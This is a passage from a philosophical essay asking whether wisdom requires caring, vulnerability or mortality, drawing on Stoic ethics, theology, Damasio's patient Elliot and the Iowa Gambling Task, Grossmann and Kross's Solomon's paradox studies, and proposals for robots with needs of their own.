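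Shakeri considers the objection that animals are optimisers too, since according to one theory brains work by reducing the errors in their predictions. He replies that a zebra does this while living a life it can lose, whereas a program has nothing at stake beyond the number it optimises. This difference is real, but it matters here only if it affects judgement. Shakeri thinks it does, because a being that doesn't care can't ask whether it should be pursuing its goal at all. His example is a hospital algorithm that is supposed to reduce costs and does so by denying care to expensive patients.

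He admits that people do this too. But he thinks a manager who uses an algorithm to schedule her staff may feel that something is deeply wrong, even while she is using it correctly. That unease, which the algorithm never feels, gives her a chance to stop.

Evidence could bear on Shakeri's argument. A language model asked to design the hospital's system can point out that cutting costs is the wrong goal. Shakeri could answer that the model learned this objection from people and is objecting to somebody else's goal. A harder test would be whether a system ever questioned its *own* task when nobody had trained it to, and kept doing so even when this lowered its score. If systems often did this, and for good reasons, Shakeri would have to give up either the claim that they don't care or the claim that only a caring being can question its goals.

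*Desire homuncularism* suggests looking instead at how a system is built. It proposes that complex desires about the world must be made up of simpler ones, and that the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, lack this structure. Finding it in a machine would be some evidence that the machine cares. It wouldn't show whether caring is necessary for understanding, because Lemelin and McCarthy would still disagree about whether a machine that translated perfectly without this structure understood the text.

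### From understanding to wisdom

If Haugeland and Lemelin are right, nothing can understand a story about embarrassment unless it has a self that can be embarrassed. That rules out wisdom in a machine without such a self only if wisdom requires this kind of understanding. Smith makes this understanding part of what he means by judgement, but anyone else who wants to rule out machine wisdom this way needs to argue that wisdom requires it.

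Suppose the woman with the rat has invited her new boss to dinner, along with an old friend who loves the story. She often tells it herself, but tonight she wants to be taken seriously. A wise friend would not bring it up. He has to know that the story is more embarrassing in front of a boss than in front of strangers, and that people like to choose when to tell stories against themselves. A language model can know these things in whatever sense it knows that *verlegen* is the right word. If he asks one on the way there, it may well advise him to leave the story out, and the dinner will go just as well even if the model has never felt embarrassed.

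In 1979 Haugeland claimed that a translator without a sense of embarrassment as a guide would go wrong. Language models seem to have a substitute, like a cook who can't taste but weighs the salt. Someone can still say that caring is part of what wisdom *is*, but the difficulty of translating "sheepish" no longer supports that view.

The substitute might fail in unfamiliar situations. Mitchell says that however much data people train AI on, it can't reliably handle "everything else". If she is right, a being that cares might judge better in situations unlike any that people have written about. That is worth testing, but critics once made much the same claim about the raincoat example, so this one may turn out to be wrong too.

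Haugeland's condition is also not enough for wisdom. His reader has to care about who it is, but a bully does too. A bully knows what embarrassment is, perhaps because he dreads it himself, and he would choose the right German word without hesitation. At the dinner, he would use that understanding to embarrass someone by asking about the rat once the boss had sat down.

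## Stilpo: the Stoic claim that the wise have nothing to lose

Haugeland thought that only a being that could be embarrassed could understand a story about embarrassment. The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that nobody could even insult a wise person. One of their heroes was Stilpo, a philosopher from the Greek city of Megara who wasn't a Stoic himself. Seneca's *On Philosophy and Friendship* tells how King Demetrius, nicknamed "Sacker of Cities", captured Megara. Stilpo lost his wife and children and walked out of the ruins alone, yet happy. When Demetrius asked whether he had lost anything, he answered, "I have all my goods with me!"

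Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, also told a version in which enemy soldiers have taken Stilpo's daughters, and Stilpo says he doesn't know what has happened to them. Many readers will find this hard to admire. But if the Stoics were right about him, people who think wisdom requires vulnerability are mistaken, because a person stops being vulnerable by becoming wise.

### Why nobody can harm the wise

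Seneca's argument is short:

1. To be harmed is to suffer something bad.
2. The only thing that is bad for a person is vice.
3. Nobody can force vice on a wise person.
4. Therefore, nobody can harm a wise person.

Most people would reject the second premise. The Stoics held that only virtue, the excellent use of reason in choosing how to act, makes a life go well. They called health, money and family "indifferent", but they thought a wise person could still prefer to have them. People naturally pursue these things, so the Stoics considered it reasonable to pursue them and called them "preferred". Seneca's wise man is content with what is left if he loses a hand or an eye, but he would rather keep them.

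He also pursues these things with what the Stoics called reservation, which means that he in effect adds "if nothing prevents it" to every aim. Sharpe's *Stoic virtue ethics* describes this as part of how the sage, the Stoics' name for a perfectly wise person, approaches everything external. Suppose a mother nursing a boy with a dangerous fever sits up all night, sends for the doctor and does everything else that might help. If he dies, a Stoic would say she still achieved what was up to her, which was to nurse him well. Someone who counts the boy's life as a good has put her happiness in the power of Fortune, as Seneca says of people who grieve for their children.

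The sage is therefore mortal but not vulnerable. Seneca says that the wise man resembles a god in every way except that he will die, which Seneca doesn't consider an evil. But the sage still has a stake in every decision, since he can choose well or badly and nothing matters more to him. So Stilpo's example doesn't help show that a being with nothing at stake could be wise.

The third premise has a gap. Becker (2004), in *Stoic Emotion*, defends a modern version of Stoicism but concedes that drugs, tumours and brain injuries can disturb people in ways no philosophical training can prevent. He also counts psychological health as part of virtue. If so, a stroke could take away the one thing that Stilpo thought nobody could take from him. Human sages would then be vulnerable after all, but being at risk of a stroke wouldn't improve their judgment.

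### Whether the sage cares

Seneca held firmly that the sage has friends. The sage wants a friend so that he has someone to sit with in illness, rescue from prison or die for. Seneca thinks that choosing friends for what they can do for you is a business deal, and that such friends leave at the first sign of trouble. But he also says that a wise man who loses a friend can soon make another, just as the sculptor Phidias could carve another statue, even though the new friend would be a different person.

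The Stoics allowed the sage three kinds of good feeling, which Becker lists from an ancient source. Joy replaces pleasure, watchfulness replaces fear, and wishing, which includes kindness and affection, replaces appetite, but nothing replaces distress. Reed argues in *The objects of Stoic εὐπάθειαι* that this omission makes sense only if the good feelings are about virtue and vice alone. Distress is a response to something bad that has already happened, and the sage has no vice of his own to be distressed about. If Reed is right, a sage whose daughter recovers from a fever might feel joy at her bravery but not at her recovery.

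But the sage does a great deal for other people. The Stoics thought that all human beings have equal worth because all of them can reason, and that we owe more to our own families only because life has placed us among them. Writing to the emperor Nero about mercy, Seneca says that the wise man will take in exiles, free captives and return children to their weeping mothers. He will dry other people's tears without adding his own, because Seneca thinks sorrow makes people bad at assessing a situation and thinking of remedies.

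This is often true, and most people would prefer a calm surgeon to a weeping one. The sage cares more than most of us if caring consists of what a person notices and does, but he doesn't care at all if it has to include being hurt when things go wrong.

### What compassion sees

In her work on Greek tragedy, Nussbaum had defended the goods that luck can destroy, and in the "Compassion" chapter of *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) she argues against the Stoics directly. She agrees with them that emotions contain judgements. On her account, to feel compassion for someone is to judge that something seriously bad has happened to them, that it wasn't their fault, and that their good matters to one's own idea of a good life. The Stoics thought that the first two judgements could never both be true, so they considered compassion irrational in the same way as believing that the earth is flat. Nussbaum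 thinks that people who feel compassion are usually right about what matters. They typically feel it when others lose their children, food, freedom or homes, and these are serious losses.

She also argues that the Stoics can't explain why anyone should help. If a hungry man already has everything he needs to live well, it is unclear what a loaf of bread would add. The ancient Stoics could answer that Zeus made people to seek food and that a good person carries out his plan, but their modern followers can't. Immanuel Kant admired the Stoic who wants a friend so that he can help him. He also admired the same man's response when the friend is beyond saving: "What's it to me?" Seneca told slave owners not to beat or sexually abuse their slaves. Nussbaum asks why he objected to this if what happens to a slave's body doesn't matter, and why he didn't object to slavery itself if it does. (She was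 more generous in an interview quoted in *comments on martha nussbaum interview* (2009), where she said that the Stoic view is hard to argue with because it is so complete and mostly consistent.)

Her criticism bears most directly on wisdom when she calls compassion "the eye through which people see the good and ill of others". She thinks someone without it can know all the facts and rules and still not see why they matter. She compares such a person to an onlooker from Mars who would step in only if ordered to.

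Stilpo's daughters illustrate her worry. He says only that he himself has lost nothing, but by the same reasoning his daughters have lost nothing either, unless captivity has made them worse people. Bravery about loss is admirable, but much less so when the loss is someone else's.

Nussbaum accepts that compassion is also flawed, because it favours people who are near and familiar. She quotes Adam Smith's example of a kind European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He says some suitable things and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Nussbaum wants education and institutions to correct this bias. The Stoic principle of equal concern would be one such correction, and a person could adopt it without believing that losses don't matter.

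### The Stoic reply

Becker thinks that critics have taken their picture of the sage from people in extreme situations, such as slaves and prisoners, who may have to let go of everything to survive. He argues that in ordinary life a Stoic loves other people in the fullest sense. The Stoics used the word *oikeiosis* for the process by which someone else's interests become part of one's own. A Stoic who loves her son this way wants him to be healthy and free for his own sake, but not at the cost of acting viciously. She also doesn't want either of them to be unable to go on without the other. If a lover wants to hear that you would be ruined without him, Becker doubts that he cares about you for your own sake.

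A modern Stoic can also answer Nussbaum about the loaf of bread. If people need health and education in order to reason and choose well, then hunger threatens the only thing a Stoic thinks is good. Nussbaum herself points out that malnourished people find it harder to develop these abilities. So a modern Stoic has a strong reason to feed a starving child, and that reason doesn't depend on Zeus.

This reply works less well for harms that leave people's reason intact. Suppose a widow is coping bravely with her husband's death and is as sensible as ever. Becker's Stoic can see that she is sad and will be kind to her. The Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius advised treating such people like a child crying over a lost toy. The child's tears are real even though the toy doesn't matter. But if a visitor thought of the widow's grief this way, she would be right to feel that he had missed something.

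She might not be able to tell, though, because a Stoic who ranks preferred things in the same order as everybody else will bring the same soup and give the same advice about selling the house. The difference would show in hard choices, where it matters *how much* worse one loss is than another. Nussbaum says that the Stoics have trouble justifying serious risks. Seneca would die for his friend because it is virtuous, but it is hard to say why it is virtuous if the friend's life isn't worth saving for its own sake.

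Nussbaum's criticism is therefore a good one, but it concerns what the sage believes about other people's losses. Someone who could not suffer a terrible loss could still think that the widow has suffered one. Nussbaum seems to allow for this when she says that imagining oneself in the same trouble is important in "human (if not necessarily in divine) compassion".

### A God who can't be hurt

In traditional Christian theology, God is perfectly wise, can't die and can't be harmed. First Things' *Does God Suffer?* explains that Christian theologians from the earliest centuries took God to be "impassible", meaning that his emotions don't change. In the eleventh century, Anselm concluded that God is merciful only in that people receive his mercy, since he feels no sorrow for them. God resembles Seneca's wise man in this respect, though God, unlike the wise man, presumably thinks people's troubles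 are real.

If there could be such a God, wisdom would require neither mortality nor vulnerability. One reply is that divine wisdom is of another kind. On the classical view, God knows everything without having to infer it, so he never has to deliberate or find out that he was wrong. Aristotle's gods, who only contemplate, are even further from practical wisdom. But this reply does little to support the case for vulnerability. If God's wisdom differs from ours because he is never uncertain, perhaps practical wisdom requires uncertainty, and an invulnerable being with limited knowledge could be uncertain too.

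Another reply is that an impassible God would lack knowledge that a wise being must have. R. T. Mullins, in a passage quoted in *The Impassable God Cannot Comprehend Suffering* (2020), gives the example of Sally, who is so deeply attached to her son Ben that her feelings depend on how he is. Nothing outside an impassible God can affect how that God feels, so Mullins concludes that such a God can't understand what it is like to be Sally.

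In *Omnisubjectivity*, the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for a very different God. She starts from a thought experiment about Mary, who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room and then sees red for the first time. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact, but her experience has certainly changed. A God who knows everything must know how it changed. Zagzebski thinks this requires knowing what each experience is like, and that nobody can know that without having the experience, at least in imagination. She concludes that God must grasp every experience of every creature from the creature's own point of view, a property she calls "omnisubjectivity".

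Zagzebski uses empathy as her model for how God knows what people feel. When a friend's mother dies, you may imagine the loss as your friend feels it, including her anger at a difficult parent, even if you get on well with your own. You know that your grief is a copy of hers. God would do this perfectly, for everyone. Zagzebski adds that a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, whereas a copy of a judgement isn't a judgement. So God would really feel Sally's fear for Ben, at full strength, without having to agree that Ben is in danger.

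In *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness* (2025), Zagzebski now doubts that a copy is close enough. She explores the idea that God and Sally are jointly the subject of Sally's fear, as two parents at a child's funeral might share a single grief, but says she isn't yet willing to endorse it.

If God feels everyone's pain, it is natural to say that he can be hurt. But he could be hurt only through his creatures, and he would know exactly what it is like to fear death without being able to die. So even if Zagzebski is right, her argument shows at most that wisdom requires a kind of vulnerability, not that it requires mortality.

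The argument is also about knowing *everything*, which is more than wisdom needs. A midwife who has never given birth may know very well when a woman in labour needs help. Zagzebski says, plausibly, that a being who shared your point of view would understand much more deeply what is good for you. Yet her God would share Cain's hatred of Abel as fully as he shared Abel's fear, and would still have to decide whose side to take. By her own account, he can't get that judgement by copying their states of mind. *Omnisubjectivity and the problem of creepy divine emotions* discusses a related objection that defenders of impassibility raise against a God with perfect empathy.

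### Counterexamples or ideals

The Stoics had few examples of a wise and invulnerable person, but such a being needs only to be possible to refute the claim that wisdom requires vulnerability. Seneca insisted that the Stoics hadn't made the sage up and suggested the Roman statesman Cato, though he admitted that such people appear only at long intervals. Stilpo's answer that he had lost nothing is weak evidence, because he had just lost his family and may have been in shock.

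It is doubtful whether a human sage is possible. Becker accepts that fear, rage and panic begin in parts of the brain that act before a person has time to think, so training can correct but not abolish them. Most of us would also say that a perfectly calm person who thought Stilpo's daughters had lost nothing important was mistaken about what matters, and so not wise. The God of classical theism need not share this mistake. But Mullins and the traditional theologians disagree about whether he could understand Sally without being open to hurt, so neither side can use him to convince the other. Both the sage and this God are ideals whose possibility is disputed, so neither is an established counterexample.

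None of these critics argues that God can't be wise because he can't die, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. A less ambitious example than either ideal also avoids Nussbaum's complaint about the Stoics. Stilpo might have a friend whom nothing can hurt, but who believes that what has happened to his daughters is terrible for them. Never having lost anything herself, she may underestimate how terrible it is, and that would be a real defect in her judgement. But she would go and look for them. By the Stoics' own standards, Stilpo should have done so too if nothing prevented it, but Seneca doesn't mention him trying in either version.

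## Elliot and Solomon: human judgement with too little and too much at stake

After his city fell and his family disappeared, Stilpo said he had lost nothing. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who spoke just as calmly about the ruin of his own life, although he had not learned this calm from any philosophy.

Elliot had a job, a family and savings until a benign tumour the size of a small orange pressed on the front of his brain. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged. He recovered well and was still highly intelligent, but he could no longer manage his life. He needed prompting to get ready for work. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend all day reading one of them, or all afternoon considering whether to arrange them by date or size. He lost that job and then others. He ignored his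 friends' warnings, went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He divorced, briefly married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

Elliot had as much at stake as anyone would, and he lost his money and his marriage. But this moved him less than it once would have. His case therefore bears on whether wisdom requires caring. It can't show that wisdom requires having something at stake, because he always had that.

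### What Elliot still knew

Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. Damasio expected him to fail the special tests that people with frontal damage usually fail, such as sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, but he passed those too. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him five tests of social and moral reasoning, which the two of them reported in 1991:

- He had to think of ways in which someone who has broken a spouse's flower pot could keep the spouse from getting angry. He thought of as many good ones as healthy people did.
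- He had to say what might happen when a bank teller hands someone too much money. He considered the consequences more often than healthy people did.
- He had to explain how a person who moved to a new neighbourhood might have come to have many good friends there. He did this impeccably.
- He looked at thirty cartoons of social situations and chose the most likely sequel to each from three others. He did as well as healthy people.
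- He had to decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and explain why. His score was "4/5", which means between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning. Studies suggest that only 11% of middle-class American men have reached the fifth stage by the age of thirty-six.

At the end of one session, after producing a long list of sensible options, Elliot smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" On most of the tests, he had only had to think of possibilities. In real life he would have had to pick one, and then other people would have reacted and changed the problem.

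Damasio took a while to notice that Elliot's emotions were also flat. In many hours of conversation Elliot never seemed sad, impatient or frustrated, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing Elliot's story than Elliot did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that such things used to affect him strongly and no longer did. Damasio's group later studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them made bad decisions and had flat emotions.

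Elliot's case is close to an experiment that nobody could ethically carry out, in which someone who already judges well loses his feelings. His judgement got worse, as one would expect if feelings guide judgement. But the brain damage might have harmed his feelings and his decisions separately. Finding both problems in twelve patients doesn't rule this out.

Feeling may also be part of how people acquire good judgement, though the evidence here is only one case. Damasio mentions a patient whose frontal lobes were damaged around birth and whose behaviour was never normal, whereas Elliot had a normal upbringing to remember.

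### Gut feelings as a filter

Damasio begins his account of how feelings could help people decide by describing how hard it would be to do so by calculation alone. Suppose a woman can win a valuable client, but only by ending an old friendship. She would have to estimate what the client will pay over the years and how much she will miss her friend, allow for both to change, and convert them into a common unit. People can't hold that much in mind at once, so she would probably lose track or give up.

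He thinks people normally avoid this with the help of "somatic markers", from the Greek word for body. When a choice turns out badly, a person feels it physically, perhaps as a sinking stomach, and her brain links the feeling with that kind of choice. Later, when she considers a similar option, some of the feeling comes back before she has started to reason, and she drops the option or looks at it more carefully. Pleasant feelings draw her towards an option, which is how the thought of a good career can get someone through medical school. She then reasons about the few options left. The marker may be unconscious, and the brain may imitate a bodily reaction without any change in the body.

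These feelings can concern somebody else's fate. Damasio gives the example of a parent who risks her life to save her child because the thought of losing the child is worse than the danger. So even if good judgement depends on such feelings, they needn't be about what happens to oneself.

More feeling doesn't always improve judgement. One of Damasio's patients, with damage like Elliot's, drove to the laboratory on icy roads. The woman in front of him skidded, panicked, hit the brakes and went into a ditch. He followed the proper procedure and drove calmly over the same patch of ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent most of half an hour going through the reasons for and against each, including the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and left. Most people would have felt after a minute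 that the choice wasn't worth the trouble. He seems to have lacked that feeling, but having someone else decide worked just as well.

It is also unclear whether the guide has to be felt. Damasio compares somatic markers with the reward system of bumblebees, which may need only three visits to learn which colour of flower is likely to have nectar. He doesn't think people decide as bees do. But if a simple chemical signal can steer a bee to better flowers, perhaps a wise being needs only something that ranks its options, whether or not the ranking is felt.

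### Four decks of cards

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, tried to reproduce Elliot's troubles with a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the penalties are arranged, or that the game will stop after 100 cards. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the amounts card by card, and the first ten from each deck work out as follows:

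| Deck | Winnings | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | $150 + $300 + $200 + $250 + $350 = $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | 10 × $50 = $500 | 5 × $50 = $250 | +$250 |
| D | 10 × $50 = $500 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better because they pay twice as much per card, but they lose an average of $25 a card, while C and D gain $25. Over 100 cards, someone who used only the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan, and someone who used only the good decks would gain the same amount.

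Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with Elliot and six similar patients. Everyone began by trying all the decks, and most preferred A and B at first. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients kept returning to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general wasn't the cause. Elliot played three more times over the following months without improving, whereas healthy players got better with practice.

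Damasio says that Elliot thought of himself as cautious, wanted to win, and knew by the end which decks were bad. After a big penalty he would avoid that deck for a few turns and then return to it. The researchers concluded that patients like him are short-sighted, giving more weight to what is about to happen than to what will happen later.

They also tried a version in which every card carried a penalty and rewards came only occasionally. Bechara and colleagues report that the patients attended more to the immediate penalties than to the later rewards, which supports this explanation. Damasio reports that Elliot played that version much like a healthy person. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since a short-sighted player should presumably have done badly in that version too.

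In another experiment, the researchers measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which depends on how much they sweat. Both groups reacted when they won or lost. After a while, healthy players also began to react just before they took a card from a bad deck, and these reactions grew as the game went on. The patients never reacted in advance. It seems, then, that they could still mind a loss when it came but lacked a reaction to one they could foresee.

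### How well the hypothesis has lasted

In 1997 the Iowa researchers made the bolder claim that healthy players start making good choices before they know which decks are good. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said, because the researchers had asked only broad questions about what was happening in the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students more specific questions as they played. Every ten cards or so, the students rated each deck, estimated what they would win and lose from it, and said which one they would pick if they could use only one.

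At every stage, most of the students could name a deck that had given them good results so far. They knew which decks were best more reliably than they chose them. Nearly all the students who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choices, so those choices could be explained without an unconscious feeling that came before the knowledge.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and hadn't measured skin conductance. Elliot's case is a better answer to Maia and McClelland, because he also knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them. Anyone who thinks knowledge is all that healthy players need has to explain why it wasn't enough for him.

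The explanation might not be a lack of feeling, though. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first penalty. Someone who was slow to give up a good first impression would lose money on it however normal his feelings were. (Elliot had no trouble giving up an old rule in the card-sorting test, which counts against this explanation in his case.)

Healthy people aren't especially good at the game either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data on 20 students who had played with the original broad questions. On average, the students took 27 of their 100 cards from deck B, about as many as from either of the good decks, and only 14 from deck A. People seem to like a deck that nearly always wins, even if it occasionally costs them a lot. The students still took 59% of their cards from the good decks, so Chiu and colleagues go too far in suspecting that nobody really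 plays with foresight. But one would expect a loss of $1,250 to leave a very nasty feeling, so the popularity of deck B is awkward for Damasio.

Elliot may also have known less than his test scores suggest. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) describes 20 patients with damage in the same region as his who were worse than healthy people at reading emotion from nonverbal signs. Elliot's tests were nearly all in words. A man who can discuss a quarrel sensibly may still not notice that the other person is getting angry, and missing such signs could have caused some of Elliot's mistakes.

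*Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* (Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin, 2025) describes the hypothesis as still controversial. It cites a 2019 review that pooled many studies and found a small to moderate link between stronger skin reactions before choosing and better play. But that link could simply mean that attentive people both sweat more and play better, whereas the hypothesis is about what happens *within* one person before a particular choice.

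Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues analysed 49 players card by card. Surprisingly, when a player's skin reacted more strongly than usual for that player, the odds of choosing a card from a bad deck rose, by about 14% for a typical increase in skin reaction. This happened mainly in the first thirty cards. Perhaps beginners feel a warning and ignore it, or perhaps they are just excited by the bigger prize.

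*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) rejects the hypothesis altogether, as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotions depend on sensing changes in one's own body. Supporters of the hypothesis admit that they have little good evidence that signals from the body itself affect decisions. But they reply, as *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) explains, that critics wrongly assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

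Colombetti, in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that we need feelings to have preferences and make decisions at all, and the second is that feelings help us by anticipating how each option will turn out in the long run. The card game tests only the second, because the patients had no trouble picking a hundred cards, even though they picked the wrong ones. There is much less evidence for the first claim, and it comes from cases like the man with two dates to choose from.

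If the claim about the long run is the only one that is true, feeling has easy substitutes. A player could write down the results of ten cards from each deck and see which decks to avoid, though Elliot might not have followed his own notes.

### Solomon's paradox

According to the Bible, King Solomon's judgement was so famous that people travelled far to consult him. When two women claimed the same baby, he ordered his men to cut it in half, then gave it to the woman who begged him to let the other woman have it. He had nothing to gain from either verdict, though his trick worked only because the real mother had so much at stake. He was much less sensible in his own life. His many marriages led him to worship other gods, and his family lost most of the kingdom.

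*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) gives the modern example of Chief Judge Solomon Wachtler, who wrote landmark opinions on protecting people from abuse by their spouses, and then went to prison for harassing his former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter. Grossmann and Kross wanted to know whether ordinary people are also wiser about other people's problems than about their own.

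In one study, 104 University of Michigan students, all in relationships, imagined one of two situations. Half imagined that their own partner had admitted sleeping with a close friend, and half imagined that their best friend's partner had made the same admission. The students then answered questions about whether they needed to know more, whether to look for a compromise, how far they had considered everyone's point of view, and how many ways things might turn out.

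Students who thought about their friend scored about one standard deviation higher overall than those who thought about themselves. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student thinking about a friend did better than about five in six of the other group.

In a second experiment, 120 students imagined the same affair. Some thought about it using "I" and "me". Others took an outsider's view by using names and "he" or "she", so that a student called Anna would ask herself why Anna was feeling this way. Among students who imagined their own partner cheating, those who took the outsider's view scored higher, and did about as well as students who were thinking about a friend.

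In the third experiment, 469 adults recruited online imagined a betrayal among friends or relatives. The results pointed the same way but were weaker. The difference between having the problem oneself and considering someone else's accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in scores, compared with 25% in the first experiment. Taking an outsider's view accounted for only 1.5%, and it narrowed the gap between the two but may not have closed it. People aged 60 to 80 did no better than people aged 20 to 40, although earlier research had found older people wiser about conflicts between strangers. Long experience doesn't seem to help as much with conflicts among friends and relatives.

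Some of the questions are odd measures of wisdom in a case like this. In the second experiment, students scored higher if they agreed that people should generally put the relationship above their own interests. A woman whose boyfriend has slept with her friend may be right to leave him at once, but she would lose points for it. The situations were also imaginary, and nobody checked whether high scorers made better decisions. Grossmann and Kross therefore have good evidence that people think more broadly about a friend's troubles than about their own, but much less evidence that they reach better conclusions.

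Anna has just as much to lose when she thinks of herself as "Anna" as when she thinks of herself as "I". If the stakes themselves distorted her judgement, changing the pronoun shouldn't help. The distortion seems to come from being absorbed in one's own side of the story. Grossmann and Kross still recommend asking whether advisers have interests of their own in the matter, which is sensible, since an adviser on commission may not try very hard to step back.

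### Concern at a distance

Elliot's life suggests that people judge badly when they feel too little, and Solomon's suggests they do so when they are too close to their own troubles. Both could be true if a good judge cares how things turn out but keeps some distance.

Several results fit this. The students in Grossmann and Kross's experiments did well when they thought about a best friend, whom they presumably cared about deeply. In the third experiment, younger adults who imagined themselves in the other person's place and thought as "I" did worse than those who used names, so people may get too close even to somebody else's problem, though the second experiment found no such difference. An outsider's view also seemed to help people in the year-long study of adversity.

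Damasio similarly says that a pilot landing in bad weather mustn't let his feelings disturb his attention to the details, but needs to feel responsible for his passengers. Damasio also describes measurements of the conductor Herbert von Karajan, whose pulse rose much more while conducting Beethoven than while landing his own jet. It rose only a little even when he had to make an emergency take-off straight after landing.

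But distance isn't enough on its own. Damasio writes that Elliot talked about his life like a "dispassionate, uninvolved spectator", which is close to what the psychologists asked their students to become. But Elliot couldn't help being detached, while the students could choose to step back from a situation that still mattered to them.

Other results fit less well. The patient on the icy road drove better than the woman in front of him, apparently without feeling anything. Elliot wanted to win the card game and reacted to his losses, so he had some concern, but he still lost. Perhaps his concern didn't extend far enough into the future, but that explanation has little to do with distance. The infidelity experiments had no group that was indifferent to the people involved, so they can't show that caring helped anyone.

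The two lines of research measured different things. One of Grossmann and Kross's measures was the number of outcomes a person could foresee, and Elliot could foresee many, so he might have scored as very wise. He had trouble making decisions, which their participants never had to do. So the findings needn't conflict. Stepping back may help people see the whole problem, and feeling may help them stop thinking about it and decide. To test this properly, researchers would have to follow people through real decisions, some about their own lives and some about a friend's or a stranger's, and see how those decisions turned out.

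None of these studies bears on mortality, because all the participants, including Elliot, were mortal and the researchers didn't compare them with anyone who wasn't. An immortal could also lose $2,000 at cards or find out that her partner had slept with her friend, and the results don't suggest that she would handle it any better or worse than a mortal would.

If a woman in that position asked Elliot for advice, he would probably be quite useful. He could think of options that she is too upset to consider, work out where each might lead, and see her partner's side of the story. If she asked him which option to take, he might compare them for hours without choosing one. But she could choose from his list herself, because she, unlike him, cares what happens.

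## Machines built to have needs of their own

Elliot could lose a job or a marriage, although losing them no longer moved him much. A computer program that gives advice apparently has nothing comparable to lose. Damasio, who described Elliot's case, has since argued that engineers could change this by building machines that can be harmed and have to look after themselves. If such machines really had something at stake, engineers could treat the claim that wisdom needs stakes of one's own as guidance for building a wise machine, rather than as a reason one can't exist.

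### Why things matter to a living thing

The idea owes a good deal to the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that things began to matter when life began. A stone remains the same stone because it consists of the same matter. *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) explains that an organism constantly replaces its matter, while the form that carries out this exchange persists. The organism dies if the exchange stops. Di Paolo's review of the book, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, describes this as a mixture of freedom and need, because an organism isn't tied to any particular particles but can't do without a supply of them.

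For a bacterium, sugar is good and acid is bad, whatever an observer thinks. Heidegger said that human beings are concerned about their own existence. Jonas extended this to every living thing, down to the single cell, though he didn't mean that a cell consciously worries.

Critics reply that Jonas was reading into chemistry the striving we know from our own lives. Jonas agreed that a physical description alone would never reveal concern. He imagined a god who was a perfect mathematician and knew nature only as matter in motion. This god could describe every molecule in an eye and still have no idea what seeing is. We know what seeing is because we are alive ourselves. Jonas also appealed to evolution: if people have purposes and are descended from simpler organisms, it would be odd for purpose to have first appeared in humans. That is a good reason to expect concern in dogs but a weaker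 one to expect it in bacteria, because descendants can have traits that their distant ancestors lacked, as birds have wings.

Even if Jonas was right about bacteria, his argument, like the one about courage, needs only the possibility of death.

He didn't think machines qualified. A machine can pursue a goal, but in his view, as Di Paolo reports it, the machine's purposes come from elsewhere and "do not feed back into its constitution". For example, losing a game does not damage a chess program. Di Paolo leaves open whether a machine would need a full metabolism to have purposes of its own or something simpler would do.

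### Robots that can be damaged

Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals these are. They think an intelligent machine should have the goal of keeping itself going, as living things do through homeostasis, which keeps the body's condition within the limits it needs to survive. They say that in animals with minds, feelings express how well this is going. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might have an equivalent of feelings, and so might care about what it did.

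Man and Damasio wanted to start robot design by "introducing vulnerability" (quoted in ScienceAlert), rather than by adding armour to make robots tougher, as engineers usually do. They suggested soft materials that can register pressure and damage, and software that combines information from several senses. A robot whose soft fingers tore on broken glass could then learn to be careful with glass without anyone writing a rule about it. They predict that such a robot's basic goals and values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed" (quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project).

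### A network that depends on what it reads

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried out a small part of this idea in software, using a neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network has a learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network adapts too slowly when things change, and if it is too high, the network changes too much after every example. Man and colleagues set up the network so that the digits 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate and 5 to 9 raised it.

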